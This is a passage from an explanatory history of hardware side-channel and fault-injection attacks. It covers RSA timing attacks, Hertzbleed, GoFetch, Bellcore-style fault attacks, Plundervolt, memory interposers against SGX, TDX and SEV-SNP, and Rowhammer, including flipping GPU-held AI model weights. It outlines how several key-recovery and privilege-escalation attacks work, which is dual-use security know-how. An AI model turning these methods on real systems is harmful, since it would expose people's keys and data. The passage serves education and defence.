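Kocher had tested his attack on his own computer, with accurate timings. Most software used a faster way of calculating RSA, which works with the two secret primes separately, and his attacks on that method were still theoretical. By 2003 many people believed that web servers were safe because running many tasks at once would hide the small timing differences. Several cryptographic libraries had no defence. OpenSSL, the most widely used open-source library for secure web connections, offered blinding as an option, but common web-server software did not switch it on.

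Brumley and Boneh, in *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical*, recovered a 1024-bit RSA key from a server on Stanford's campus. They attacked from a computer in another building about half a mile away, with three routers in between. The attack took about 1.4 million queries and two hours.

They found one of the primes, *q*, one binary digit at a time, much as Genkin and colleagues later did using sound. For each digit, they timed how long the server took to decrypt two numbers that began with the digits already known, one continuing with a 0 and the other with a 1. If *q* lay between the two numbers, the next digit was 0 and the times differed noticeably. If both numbers were smaller than *q*, the digit was 1 and the times were similar.

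The difference came from two shortcuts in OpenSSL's arithmetic. One made numbers just below *q* slower to process than numbers just above it, and the other did the reverse, so the sign of the difference changed during the attack. Brumley and Boneh timed 400 neighbouring numbers seven times each to overcome the noise. As in the acoustic attack, they needed only half the digits of *q*, because a method devised by Coppersmith of the DES team could recover the rest.

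In another of Brumley and Boneh's experiments, adding six instructions that do nothing changed the timing pattern so much that the signal for one digit reversed. A library might therefore pass a timing test and then become vulnerable after an unrelated update. Blinding defeated the attack. OpenSSL turned blinding on by default in its next release, seven years after Kocher recommended it. Brumley and Boneh had demonstrated the attack only on a local network, and they estimated that it would work where delays varied by less than a millisecond.

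### Constant-time code

Blinding depends on the algebra of RSA and similar methods, so programmers also needed a more general defence. They settled on constant-time code, which must not use a secret to decide which instructions to run or which memory address to read. It must also avoid giving secrets to instructions whose duration depends on the values they process. *SoK* (Billy Bob Brumley, 2026) traces the history of constant-time code. He is not the Brumley of the Stanford attack.

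Suppose a program should keep *a* if a secret bit is 1 and *b* if it is 0. An ordinary program branches, and the two branches may take different times. A constant-time program turns the secret bit into a mask *m*, which is all ones or all zeros, and calculates

(*a* AND *m*) OR (*b* AND NOT *m*).

It does the same work in both cases, and the mask erases the unwanted value.

An early version of the rules, from 2004 and 2005, banned secret-dependent branches but let programs use secrets to choose which table entries to read. This suited smart cards without caches, but cache attacks soon defeated the approach on ordinary computers. Intel then promoted a compromise that let a secret select an address within a single cache block. Three research groups had already advised against this, and in 2016 an attack called CacheBleed recovered an RSA key from code that Intel had contributed to OpenSSL as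 a defence. Billy Bob Brumley concludes that attackers have eventually exploited every relaxation of the strict rules.

The strict rules can fail too, because programmers apply them to source code but processors run the compiler's output. In 2024 Antoon Purnal found that recent versions of Clang, a widely used compiler, turned a mask into a branch on a secret when compiling the reference code for ML-KEM, one of NIST's new post-quantum standards. Clang had no back door, but as with Thompson's compiler, the problem existed only in the executable, so tools that check source code would have missed it.

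A flaw called KyberSlash affected many programs for Kyber, the algorithm on which ML-KEM is based. These programs divided a secret by a fixed public number, and the programmers expected compilers to replace the division with faster, fixed-time operations. Some compilers instead used the processor's division instruction, which takes longer for some numbers than others. The same mistake turned up in 2026 in a library for a related signature standard. Developers can now use ML-KEM code with a formal proof, and the compiler project LLVM now lets programmers protect selected constant-time code, though only in some cases.

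Other leaks begin in the standards for using cryptography. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker could decrypt an RSA message by sending altered versions to a server and learning which ones had valid padding. Developers made servers hide whether the padding was valid, but small timing differences still revealed it, and researchers later found nine variations of the attack in patched software. In June 2026 Billy Bob Brumley reported a leak in how OpenSSL and Google's version of it, BoringSSL, load elliptic-curve private keys. The signal was several orders of magnitude stronger in BoringSSL, although its developers had adopted the stricter threat model.

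### Hertzbleed: when frequency depends on data

Constant-time code aims to use the same number of processor cycles whatever the secret is. Programmers had assumed that the length of a cycle did not depend on the secret either, but it can, because modern processors adjust their frequency to stay within power and heat limits, and power use depends on the data.

Power analysis had required a probe or special access to the processor's power readings. In 2022, Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues showed in *Hertzbleed* that an attacker could get some of the same information by timing calculations, even from another computer. They ran the same instructions in a loop on an Intel processor and changed only the number of ones in a 64-bit input. The processor alternated between 4.3 and 4.4 gigahertz, and it spent more time at the lower frequency when the input had more ones. A calculation of a billion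 cycles takes about 233 milliseconds at 4.3 gigahertz and 227 at 4.4, so the running time depended on the input.

The frequency reflects millions of cycles at once, so the attackers needed to magnify the effect of each key bit. They chose SIKE, a candidate for post-quantum encryption, and sent it messages designed to produce a zero if the next key bit had a certain value. Once that happened, the calculation kept producing zeros until the end, which used less power and let the processor run faster. Over a network, they recovered complete keys from Cloudflare's constant-time library in 36 hours and from Microsoft's in 89. Patrick (2022), in *HertzBleed*, a reply on NIST's post-quantum mailing list, pointed out that people already knew the trick with zeros from physical attacks. This attack was alarming because it worked remotely.

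Intel and AMD did not plan to change their processors' internal software, but Intel advised programmers to harden their own code. Cloudflare and Microsoft began rejecting the harmful messages, which slowed decryption by 5 and 11 per cent respectively, according to the researchers' page, *Hertzbleed Attack*. Turning off the processor's highest frequencies usually prevents the attack too, but it slows everything down. The researchers say Hertzbleed is not a bug, because the processor's frequency adjustment is a useful feature that works as intended.

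Mathematicians soon found a separate way to break SIKE using only public information, which careful programming could not prevent. A year after the first Hertzbleed paper, Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues extended the attack to two other cryptographic methods and to stealing pixels from web pages in Chrome. In *DVFS Frequently Leaks Secrets*, they called the channel coarse, noisy and difficult to exploit.

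### GoFetch: when hardware treats data as an address

A processor saves time by fetching data from memory before a program needs it. The unit that does this, the prefetcher, traditionally predicts the next address from the addresses the program has already used. In constant-time code those addresses do not depend on secrets, so this kind of prefetcher does not leak them. Apple's M1 processor, released in 2020, has a prefetcher that also examines the data. If a number in memory looks like an address, the prefetcher fetches whatever is stored there.

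Researchers had warned about prefetchers of this type before anyone found one in a commercial processor. In 2022 a team found one in Apple's processors and concluded that it acted only when a program worked through a list of addresses. Cryptographic code rarely does that, so the danger seemed limited. Two years later, *GoFetch*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, showed that the prefetcher would act on almost any number a program loaded that resembled a nearby address.

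A program may combine a secret *s* with an attacker's input *x* and store *s* ⊕ *x*. The attacker can choose *x* so that the result looks like an address only if a guess about *s* is right. If it does, the prefetcher loads the data at that address into the cache, even though the program itself never uses the result as an address. A second program on the same computer can then test the guess by checking whether that data is in the cache.

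Chen and colleagues extracted keys from four constant-time programs, two for older methods and two for the post-quantum methods Kyber and Dilithium. Extracting the Kyber key took 59 minutes of measurement and five hours of calculation. The key for Dilithium, a signature method, took ten hours of measurement and five hours of calculation.

Kyber has a proof of security against attackers who submit messages they choose, assuming that a certain mathematical problem is hard. To protect against such messages, the scheme decrypts each one, encrypts the result again and compares this with the message it received. If they differ, it rejects the message without revealing what it decrypted. But the program has to decrypt the message before it can check it, so the result is briefly in memory, where the prefetcher can read it. The attackers sent messages that decrypted to an address only if one number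 in the secret key was above a certain value. Any program that follows the same procedure has this problem, even if it is carefully written.

OpenSSL's developers replied that attacks from the same computer were outside their threat model, and the Go language's cryptography team rated the attack as low severity. The objection has some force, because an attacker who can already run a program on someone's laptop often has easier ways to steal from it, but it is weaker where strangers share a computer. Kyber's designers agreed that a lasting solution had to come from hardware.

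Programs can switch the prefetcher off on Apple's M3. A developer found a hidden setting that does the same on the M1 and M2, but macOS could not use it as of April 2024, when the researchers last updated their *GoFetch* page. Intel's version acts in fewer situations and can also be switched off. Both companies advise programmers to turn the prefetcher off only while their code handles secrets, so that other work stays fast.

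Sprengers, Bognar and colleagues (2026) found in *SecDMP* that this is not enough. When the program goes back to ordinary work, its secrets are often still in memory, and a prefetcher may read a secret because the secret sits beside public data or because an attacker has misled the processor's predictions. By then researchers had found such prefetchers in several Apple, Intel and Arm processors. Sprengers and colleagues built a prefetcher that ignores any memory a programmer has marked as secret, and proved that it leaks nothing beyond what the same processor would leak without it. It slowed their test programs by 0.36 per cent on average and 3.3 per cent at worst. So far it exists only on a research processor, and the proof assumes that programmers mark every secret correctly.

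## 1996 to today: secrets revealed by making chips miscalculate

Kocher's attacks work on a device that is calculating correctly. In October 1996, ten months after his first announcement, Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton (1996) showed in *On the Importance of Checking Computations* that a device can reveal more when it miscalculates. They worked at Bellcore, a research company serving the American regional telephone companies. Deliberately causing a device to make errors is called fault injection. Engineers already guarded satellites and large computer memories against random errors, but for reliability. An American standard for cryptographic equipment had suggested that hardware faults might compromise security, without showing how much damage they could do.

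### One wrong signature

To sign a message *x* with RSA, a computer calculates

*S* = *x*<sup>*d*</sup> mod *N*,

where *d* is the private key and *N* is the product of two secret primes, *p* and *q*. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the public exponent *e*, which gives back *x*.

Most software takes a shortcut based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. It calculates the signature modulo *p* and modulo *q* separately, then combines the two remainders. Each calculation uses numbers and exponents about half as long, so it takes an eighth of the time, and the whole signature takes a quarter.

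As a small example, let *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *N* = 77, *e* = 7 and *d* = 43, and let the message be 2. Dividing 2⁴³ by 7 leaves 2, and dividing it by 11 leaves 8. The only number from 0 to 76 that leaves both remainders is 30, which is the correct signature. If a fault changes the second remainder from 8 to 9, the computer combines 2 and 9 and releases 9 as the signature.

The correct and faulty signatures leave the same remainder when divided by 7 but not when divided by 11. Their difference is therefore a multiple of 7 and not of 11, and

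gcd(30 − 9, 77) = gcd(21, 77) = 7,

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. The attacker now has one prime, gets the other by division, and can calculate the private key. Nobody knows how to factor a full-sized *N* directly on an ordinary computer, but a greatest common divisor takes a fraction of a second. The kind of error doesn't matter as long as it affects only one of the two halves.

Arjen Lenstra, another cryptographer, soon noticed that the attacker does not need the correct signature. Raising it to the power *e* would only give back the message, which the attacker usually knows already. So the attacker raises the faulty signature to that power and subtracts the message:

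gcd(9⁷ − 2, 77) = 7.

Software that avoids the shortcut is harder to attack. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton (2001) estimate in *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations* that recovering a 1024-bit key from it would take about 1,000 faulty signatures. They also attack two protocols for proving one's identity: Fiat–Shamir, with about 10 faults, and Schnorr, with about 10,000.

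All this was theoretical, and they knew of no published experiments. They thought that causing useful faults in a smart card would probably cost more than it was worth, since most cards had sensors to detect tampering. They worried as much about accidents, such as a random error at a certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites. In 2023 Keegan Ryan and colleagues searched billions of records from internet scans and recovered 189 private RSA keys from signatures that had gone wrong by accident, mostly on SSH servers.

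### Differential fault analysis

Biham and Shamir extended the idea to DES within weeks. Their earlier attack required predicting how a difference would spread through nearly the whole cipher, but a fault lets the attacker introduce the difference near the end.

The attacker encrypts the same message twice and disturbs the device during one of the runs. If the fault flips a bit just before the last round, the attacker can work out from the two outputs what entered that round in each run and how the results of its S-boxes differed. For each affected S-box, only a few values of its piece of the key fit, by the same reasoning that left two values out of sixteen in the earlier table. Each further fault gives another short list, and only the correct value is on all of them. This gives 48 of the 56 key bits, and the attacker can find the other eight by trying all 256 combinations. Biham and Shamir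 estimated that 50 to 200 outputs would be enough, even if the faults struck at random.

They also found a way to recover the key of a cipher whose design the attacker does not know. The method works only if faults in the memory holding the key turn ones into zeros and never the reverse. The attacker keeps causing faults, recording an output after each, until the key is all zeros. The attacker then works backwards through the recorded outputs with a similar device that accepts chosen keys, restoring the key one bit at a time.

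### Voltage, clock and light

In each clock cycle, signals pass through a chain of transistors, and they must settle before the next tick, when the chip stores the result. If the tick comes too early, the chip may store the wrong value. Lowering the voltage can have the same effect because it makes the transistors switch more slowly. A smart card gets its clock and power from the card reader, so an attacker who builds the reader controls both.

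In 1996, when banks and pay-television companies were relying on smart cards to keep keys secret from the people carrying them, Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn warned in *Tamper Resistance: A Cautionary Note* that a brief glitch in the clock or power can make a card skip an instruction. An attacker can use such a glitch to extract a key without cryptanalysis. If a card is sending a reply one byte at a time and the glitch disrupts the instruction that ends the reply, the card keeps sending whatever comes next in its memory, which may include the key. Randal treats the paper as the first mention, though a brief one, of these techniques against smart cards.

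Chip makers could add sensors for unusual voltages and clock speeds, but these did not detect light. In 2002 Sergei Skorobogatov and Anderson removed the packaging from a microcontroller, put it under a microscope and flipped individual bits of its memory with a $30 second-hand camera flash. Boneh and colleagues had overestimated the cost of inducing faults.

### Checks and what they cost

The simplest defence against the Bellcore attack is to verify each signature before releasing it. With a public exponent of 3, this takes two multiplications, which adds roughly half a per cent to the work of signing with a 1024-bit key. With the more common exponent of 65,537, the check adds about 4 per cent. A very long public exponent can make the check take more work than signing.

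Shamir proposed an alternative that adds negligible computation for any exponent. The signer picks a small random number *r* and calculates the two halves modulo *pr* and *qr*. Without an error, both results leave the same remainder when divided by *r*. In the toy example with *r* = 5, the halves are 2⁴³ mod 35 = 23 and 2⁴³ mod 55 = 8, and both leave 3. If a fault turned the 8 into a 9, that half would leave 4, and the signer would release nothing. With a 32-bit *r*, a random error has about one chance in four billion of going unnoticed. The check doesn't cover errors in the step that combines the halves.

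A cipher such as AES has no check that needs so little computation. The device can encrypt the message twice and compare the results, or decrypt the result and compare it with the original message. Either method roughly doubles the time, or the size of the circuit if two copies run side by side. Repeating a calculation also misses permanent faults. Intel's first Pentium processors had a mistake in their division circuit, discovered in 1994, and would have given the same wrong answer both times.

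Checking a device's output cannot detect some faults. In Boneh and colleagues' attacks on identification protocols, a fault corrupts a stored random number while the device is waiting for a message. The device then calculates correctly from the wrong number. The researchers recommended protecting such stored values with error-detecting bits.

Attackers can also use a second glitch to skip the check, or learn from which answers pass it. Christoph Dobraunig and colleagues showed in 2018 that an attacker can work out the key from enough answers that pass the check, without ever seeing a wrong one. If a fault forces a certain bit to 0 and the answer is still correct, the bit was probably 0 already.

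### CLKSCREW and Plundervolt

For two decades, most fault attacks required physical access to the device. But phones and laptops contain circuits that change the processor's voltage and clock speed to save energy when it has little to do, and the operating system controls these circuits. Designers had treated these controls as power management and had not considered them part of the barrier between trusted and untrusted software.

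In 2017 Adrian Tang, Simha Sethumadhavan and Salvatore Stolfo of Columbia University attacked a Nexus 6 phone through its software controls for clock speed and voltage. The phone's processor had TrustZone, an Arm feature that keeps sensitive programs in a protected area the operating system cannot read. But the protected programs ran on the same clock and voltage as everything else. The attack, CLKSCREW, briefly pushed the processor beyond its safe limits while a protected program was running. A single AES result with the right kind of error narrowed the key to a few thousand candidates. The researchers also disrupted the check of an RSA signature, so that TrustZone accepted a program they had signed themselves.

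CLKSCREW's developers reported that the companies they notified were receptive and working on the problem. A complete fix was difficult because the hardware accepted combinations of speed and voltage it could not sustain.

Plundervolt, which Kit Murdock and colleagues disclosed in December 2019, did much the same to Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX). SGX runs a program in an enclave, an area of memory meant to stay private even if an attacker controls the operating system. Intel's processors had an undocumented voltage control, which laptop owners used to reduce heat and gamers used to gain speed. Lowering the voltage at the right moment made multiplications inside the enclave produce wrong results. A single faulty RSA result was enough to recover the key with Lenstra's formula, 23 years after he proposed it. Recovering an AES key took a few minutes.

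Murdock and colleagues also caused errors in the multiplications that programs use to compute memory addresses. These errors could make a bug-free program write outside its own memory, so even a proof that the program is correct gives less assurance. Intel issued updates that let computer makers lock the voltage control, so some laptop owners lost a useful setting. It also changed SGX so that remote users could tell whether the control was locked.

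The lock blocked only software attacks. In 2021, Zitai Chen and colleagues at the University of Birmingham produced the same faults on a patched machine by connecting a board costing about $30 to its voltage regulator. Intel replied that attacks that require opening the case were outside SGX's threat model.

Software can cause faults without changing the voltage. Rowhammer does this by accessing memory. *CacheWarp*, a 2023 attack on AMD's protected virtual machines, discards recent changes before they reach memory, so the victim continues with old values. Its discoverers used it to recover an RSA key and to log in to a server without a password. AMD had said that its latest protection, SEV-SNP, prevented attacks on integrity. It issued an update because its threat model assumes that the machine owner's software may be hostile.

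### Boards between processor and memory

SGX, SEV-SNP and Intel's newer Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) are forms of confidential computing, which aims to protect a program's data even from the owner of the machine. Cloud companies sell it to customers who don't want to trust them. The processor encrypts everything it sends to memory. It also signs an attestation, a report that lets a remote customer confirm which software started on a genuine, protected processor.

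The memory encryption has to cover hundreds of gigabytes without slowing the machine much, so designers left out two protections. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, and nothing checks that the data read back is the latest version. An attacker can exploit both omissions by inserting an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. Researchers once estimated that such equipment cost about $170,000.

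| Attack | Cost of parts | Memory | What the board does | Protection broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Under $50 | DDR4 | Redirects reads and writes | SGX, SEV-SNP |
| WireTap, 2025 | About $1,000 | DDR4 | Records encrypted traffic | SGX |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Records encrypted traffic | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |
| DDRop, 2026 | $159 | DDR5 | Discards writes | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |

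WireTap and TEE.fail are side-channel attacks that exploit the repetition, using a board that reads data without changing it. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the method as building a dictionary that matches encrypted values to the originals, which works when there are few possible originals. The researchers used it to extract keys, including those that sign attestations. Schneier (2025) reports in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail takes three minutes, though the attacker must also control the operating system.

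Battering RAM alters what the processor reads. AMD had already dealt with a related attack, BadRAM, in which a memory module misreported its size so that two addresses led to the same memory location. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists firmware updates that check for such overlaps when the machine starts. The Battering RAM board behaves normally during startup and redirects addresses only later (The Hacker News, 2025).

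DDR5, the newer type of memory, made such redirection impractical. In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues found in *DDRop* that they could make selected writes disappear instead. The processor later reads the old contents, which still decrypt correctly. Their $159 figure covers parts priced at a quantity of ten and excludes labour and development. An attacker needs a few minutes with the server to install the board and can do the rest through software.

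When TDX's trusted firmware sets up a new page table, which lists the memory a virtual machine may use, it fills the table with blank entries. The researchers discarded those writes, so old entries they had chosen stayed in place and gave their own virtual machine access to any address. They could then switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copy its memory and restore the original settings. Each attempt to switch modes had a 50 per cent chance of success. They could also give a virtual machine with a back door the attestation of a trusted one.

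TDX has an optional stronger mode, which stops the attack on the victim's machine but not the forged attestation. This mode stores a 28-bit code with each small block of memory, calculated from the encrypted data, its address and a secret key (Intel, 2026). Altered data has about one chance in 268 million of passing. The code takes up space otherwise used for correcting errors, so the machine becomes somewhat less reliable. The code includes no date or version number, so an old block with its old code still passes. The first SGX processors did check for old data, using a tree of counters, but they could protect only about 128 megabytes.

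### Are physical attacks fairly out of scope?

Intel and AMD declined to fix the three attacks of 2025, saying that physical attacks of this kind lie outside their threat models. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) refers customers to a table in its technical documentation that covers a thief who removes memory chips and then reads them, but not someone who tampers with the memory connection while a virtual machine is running. Intel advised customers to run servers in secure buildings and choose cloud companies with independent physical security, according to The Hacker News (2025).

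The exclusion predates the attacks, and the companies had reasons for it. Adding the missing protections to memory encryption would require new processors and probably slow them down. Many customers mainly fear other tenants, remote intruders or administrators who can log in to the server but cannot physically reach it. Confidential computing can still help against all of these, because an interposer attack requires both physical access to the server and control of its software.

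But the cloud company itself has both. De Meulemeester and colleagues write that a board could be installed by technicians, through tampering during delivery or on orders from law enforcement. A customer who relies on the company's guards and auditors is trusting the company again, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary.

The advice about secure buildings also applies only if the attacker has to reach the victim's server. Someone who extracts an attestation key from their own server may be able to pose as a protected machine, wherever it is. WireTap considers blockchain networks, including Phala and Secret Network, that rely on SGX to keep transactions private from the people running the computers. An operator could read those transactions or collect rewards dishonestly, and security at other data centres would not prevent it.

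The vendors have not applied the boundary strictly either. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes another physical attack that AMD placed outside its threat model but fixed anyway, as it had fixed BadRAM. Firmware updates were enough in both cases. The effort a fix takes therefore seems to matter at least as much as the kind of access an attacker needs.

XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on SEV-SNP that needs no added hardware, so locking the server room would not stop it. Hostile software redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls, so the startup checks pass while important memory protections remain unset. The attacker can then read and change a customer's memory or forge attestations. This attack falls inside the threat model, since SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a hostile owner's software.

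The vendors' reply fairly describes what their technical documents promise, but it does not support the broader claim that customers need not trust the cloud company. For networks whose operators keep the servers themselves, it also excludes the most obvious attacker, the operator.

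## 2012 to today: Rowhammer and the failure of memory isolation

With Rowhammer, an ordinary program can corrupt memory that belongs to other programs just by reading its own. Unlike attacks that put a board between the processor and memory, Rowhammer doesn't require opening the server.

Operating systems keep programs apart by giving each its own areas of memory, and the processor checks every access. This works only if reading an address changes nothing and writing to an address changes only that address. The assumption was so basic that few people thought to state it. In 2014, Kim, Daly and colleagues showed in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* that it was false for most of the memory they tested.

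### Cells, rows and refresh

A computer's main memory, called DRAM, stores each bit in a cell made of a capacitor, which is either charged or empty, and a transistor that acts as its switch. The cells form a grid, with a wire called a wordline along each row. When the chip raises the voltage on a wordline, it opens the row, connecting all its capacitors to a row buffer. Reading the charges destroys them, so the buffer immediately writes them back. Further reads of that row come from the buffer until a program needs another row in the same bank, a group of rows that share one buffer. The chip then closes the first row and opens the other.

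Capacitors leak, so the computer has to refresh every row regularly. In DDR3, the standard memory of the time, it did so every 64 milliseconds. Opening a row rewrites its contents, so refreshing a row is electrically the same as opening it.

Each change of voltage on a wordline slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows and makes some of their cells leak faster. Kim and colleagues suggested several possible causes, including electrical coupling that partly switches on neighbouring transistors. A single disturbance is harmless, but if a program alternates between two rows in one bank, the chip has to keep opening and closing both. In the weakest module they tested, 139,000 openings of one row were enough to change a bit nearby. A bank can open a row about every 50 nanoseconds, so a program alternating between two rows can open each one that many times in about 14 milliseconds, well within the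 64 milliseconds between refreshes.

They ran such a program on computers with Intel and AMD processors. On the Intel machines, each run changed about 8,000 to 11,500 bits in a 2-gigabyte module, although the program never wrote to memory. The AMD machine, which accessed memory about half as fast, produced at most 47 changes. A second program, which read a single address repeatedly and so kept its row open, caused no errors.

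Kim and colleagues tested 129 modules from the three major manufacturers on a specialised rig and found errors in 110. The oldest vulnerable module dated from 2010, and every tested module from 2012 and 2013 was vulnerable.

### Why smaller cells made it worse

Manufacturers had known since the first commercial DRAM chip, the Intel 1103, that cells could disturb one another. They dealt with this by isolating cells better and testing chips before sale. But smaller cells hold less charge, so a smaller leak changes the stored value, and they sit closer together, which strengthens the coupling between them. They also vary more, so each chip contains more unusually weak cells.

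| Memory | Openings needed to change a bit | Published |
|---|---|---|
| DDR3 | 139,000 of one neighbouring row | 2014 |
| DDR4 | 10,000 of each of two neighbours | 2020 |
| LPDDR4, used in phones | 4,800 of each of two neighbours | 2020 |
| DDR5 | 5,000 to 12,000 of each of two neighbours | Since 2020 |

Attacking from both sides is more efficient, so the table slightly exaggerates the decline. The total number of activations, counting both neighbours, fell from 139,000 to 9,600, about 14-fold. The threshold has since levelled off, and Taneja and Qureshi report in *From Fleet to Lab* (2026) that the industry does not expect it to fall below a few thousand.

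### From reliability problem to full control

Industry knew about the effect by 2012, when Intel filed several patent applications on "row hammer". According to Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem*, people initially considered it a reliability issue. Reliability depends on how often errors happen by accident, and few ordinary programs open the same row a hundred thousand times between refreshes, but an attacker can do this deliberately and choose where.

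Onur Mutlu, whose group did the 2014 study, recalls in *Retrospective* (2023) that MICRO, a leading conference on processor design, rejected the paper after the group submitted it in May 2013. ISCA, another leading conference, accepted an expanded version the next year, over the objections of two of its six reviewers. The group warned in the paper that somebody could probably turn the effect into an attack "with some engineering effort", but left that work to others.

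Seaborn and Dullien took it up and published two attacks in 2015 on the blog of Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws. The more powerful attack changed a page table, the list that the processor uses to translate a program's addresses into physical locations. Only the operating system may write to page tables, because anyone who can edit one can reach any part of memory. The attack had three stages:

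1. The program searched its own memory for a bit that Rowhammer could change. Weak cells tend to fail repeatedly, so it could test them in advance and choose one in a useful position.
2. It gave up the page containing that bit and made the operating system fill most of memory with page tables for the program. The operating system would probably put one of them in the vulnerable page.
3. It hammered the neighbouring rows until the bit changed. The damaged entry now pointed to a different page, which was probably another of the program's own page tables.

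The program could then edit that table and read or write all physical memory.

The other attack escaped from Native Client, a Google system that checked a program's code for unsafe instructions before running it. The checker had judged the original code correctly, but it relied on memory staying the same, and Rowhammer changed the code after the check. The attack used an instruction that removes data from the processor's cache, so that every read would go to the memory chip. Google stopped Native Client programs from using that instruction, but operating systems could not block it for ordinary programs. By 2018, researchers had also built attacks that worked from JavaScript on a web page, on phones, between virtual machines and over a network, according to Mutlu's references.

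Rowhammer can also reveal secrets. Whether a cell fails depends partly on the bits stored beside it, so an attacker can infer the neighbouring data by watching which of their own bits change. Andrew Kwong and colleagues used this method, RAMBleed, to steal an RSA key from an SSH server. Another group recovered keys for secure web connections from signatures corrupted by Rowhammer. Boneh and colleagues had warned that faults could expose keys in this way.

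### Faster refresh and the "RowHammer-free" claim

Almost all computer makers first responded by refreshing memory more often, which they could do on machines already in use. They hoped that attackers would run out of time between refreshes. But refreshing every 32 milliseconds instead of 64 still leaves enough time to open a row about 640,000 times, far more than the 139,000 needed for the weakest module. Stopping the attack on that module would have required a refresh about every 7 milliseconds, which would have considerably slowed the machine and increased its energy use.

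Servers also had error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra bits that typically let the computer correct one wrong bit in a block and detect two. Its designers expected rare, random errors that would seldom occur together in the same block. In 2019 Lucian Cojocar and colleagues showed that an attacker could find several weak bits in one block and change them all at once without the error being detected.

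For DDR4, memory makers added target row refresh (TRR), which identifies rows that a program opens unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. They said the new chips were free of Rowhammer but kept the details of TRR secret. TRR could track only a few rows at once, enough to stop an attacker who hammered one or two. In 2020 Pietro Frigo and colleagues, including Mutlu, overloaded it by hammering many rows at once. Their program, TRRespass, changed bits in 13 of 42 DDR4 modules.

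TRRespass opened all its rows equally often, and many modules withstood it. Patrick Jattke and colleagues found that trackers checked for frequently opened rows only at certain moments. Their program, Blacksmith, varied the timing so that it opened decoy rows at those moments and opened the rows beside the victim most often the rest of the time. It changed bits in all 40 DDR4 modules they tested.

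Attackers also got past TRR without hiding which rows they were hammering. TRR's designers had assumed that hammering a row endangered only its immediate neighbours. In Half-Double, which Google disclosed in 2021, the attacker hammers a row two places from the victim. TRR responds by refreshing the row between them, but refreshing a row means opening it, so these refreshes help to disturb the victim.

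In 2023 Haocong Luo and colleagues described RowPress, an attack that keeps a row open for longer each time. This reduced the number of openings needed to flip bits by a factor of ten to a hundred, and in extreme cases one opening was enough, so the number of openings is not always a reliable measure of the risk. A memory controller can limit RowPress by closing rows promptly, but it then has to reopen them more often for programs that use the same row repeatedly.

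### DDR5 and AMD's slower refresh

DDR5 looked much stronger. In *ZenHammer*, Jattke, Wipfli and colleagues (2024) reported the first DDR5 bit flips on an ordinary computer, but in only one of the ten modules they tested. They said attacking DDR5 would require better patterns.

A year later, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Google worked out how the new trackers operated (*Phoenix*, 2026). The trackers had fewer blind spots than those in DDR4, and these were spread over many refreshes, so an attack had to stay synchronised with the memory for thousands of refreshes. Phoenix corrected its timing whenever it lost synchronisation. It changed bits in all 15 of the SK Hynix modules tested and took full control of a desktop computer with default settings in as little as 109 seconds.

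The researchers tested only SK Hynix modules because working out each manufacturer's tracker takes so much effort. They warned against assuming that other brands were safe. SecurityWeek reported that tripling the refresh rate stopped Phoenix but slowed the computer by 8.4 per cent.

AMD changed the refresh scheme differently, with Mixed Refresh Mode, and began releasing updates for consumer machines in September 2025. By October 2026, new firmware for many desktop boards had made the mode the default, according to Antipov (2026), in *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки*. The mode can reduce performance, but nobody appears to have published measurements, and the 8.4 per cent figure applies to a different method. Some computers with memory tuned for speed may crash or no longer start reliably. Their owners can restore the old mode, but they lose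 the protection. Antipov calls the attack hypothetical because nobody has confirmed a Rowhammer attack outside research.

The complaint is reasonable for someone who uses a home computer mainly for games. As with GoFetch, the danger is greater where strangers share a machine, so a cloud company has more reason to accept a slowdown.

### Graphics memory and AI models

Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most AI models, have their own memory. It takes longer to access than an ordinary processor's memory and is refreshed more often, so it is harder to hammer. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) overcame both obstacles by hammering from many parallel threads. On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a popular workstation card, they changed eight bits across the four banks they attacked.

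Changing a single bit can severely reduce an AI model's accuracy. Models store what they have learned as numbers called weights, often using 16 bits for each. Five of those bits hold an exponent, which sets the size of the number. Changing the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, so 0.5 becomes 32,768. Lin and colleagues reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56 to 80 per cent with a single such change in each. These models were older and much smaller than current language models, so the result does not establish how badly one wrong weight would affect a newer system.

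In July 2025 NVIDIA advised customers to turn on ECC, which could correct the isolated errors in GPUHammer. ECC uses some of the card's memory and can slow it down, and *GPUBreach* (2026) found two cloud providers renting out cards with ECC off by default. The paper's attack changed the GPU's page tables, much as Seaborn and Dullien had done on ordinary computers, and could take over the whole system.

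NVIDIA's advice relied on errors being too rare for several to fall in the same block. In August 2026, Lin, Qu and colleagues used uneven patterns like Blacksmith's to produce far more errors in *GPUThor*. With ECC off, they changed about 114,000 bits per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 in GPUHammer. Across four card models, they found 387 blocks with two changed bits and two blocks with three.

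If three bits in a block change, the A6000's ECC may "correct" the data to another wrong value without reporting an error. With ECC on, the researchers caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour, according to the paper. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) gives a lower rate of 11 in a day, plus one undetected error. Each detected uncorrectable error stops all work on the card until someone resets it.

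The team also took full control of the host computer with ECC on. The attack sometimes worked even when ECC detected the corruption, because the card kept using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before it shut down. They tested ECC only on the A6000, because the other three cards were rented from a cloud provider that did not let them turn it on.

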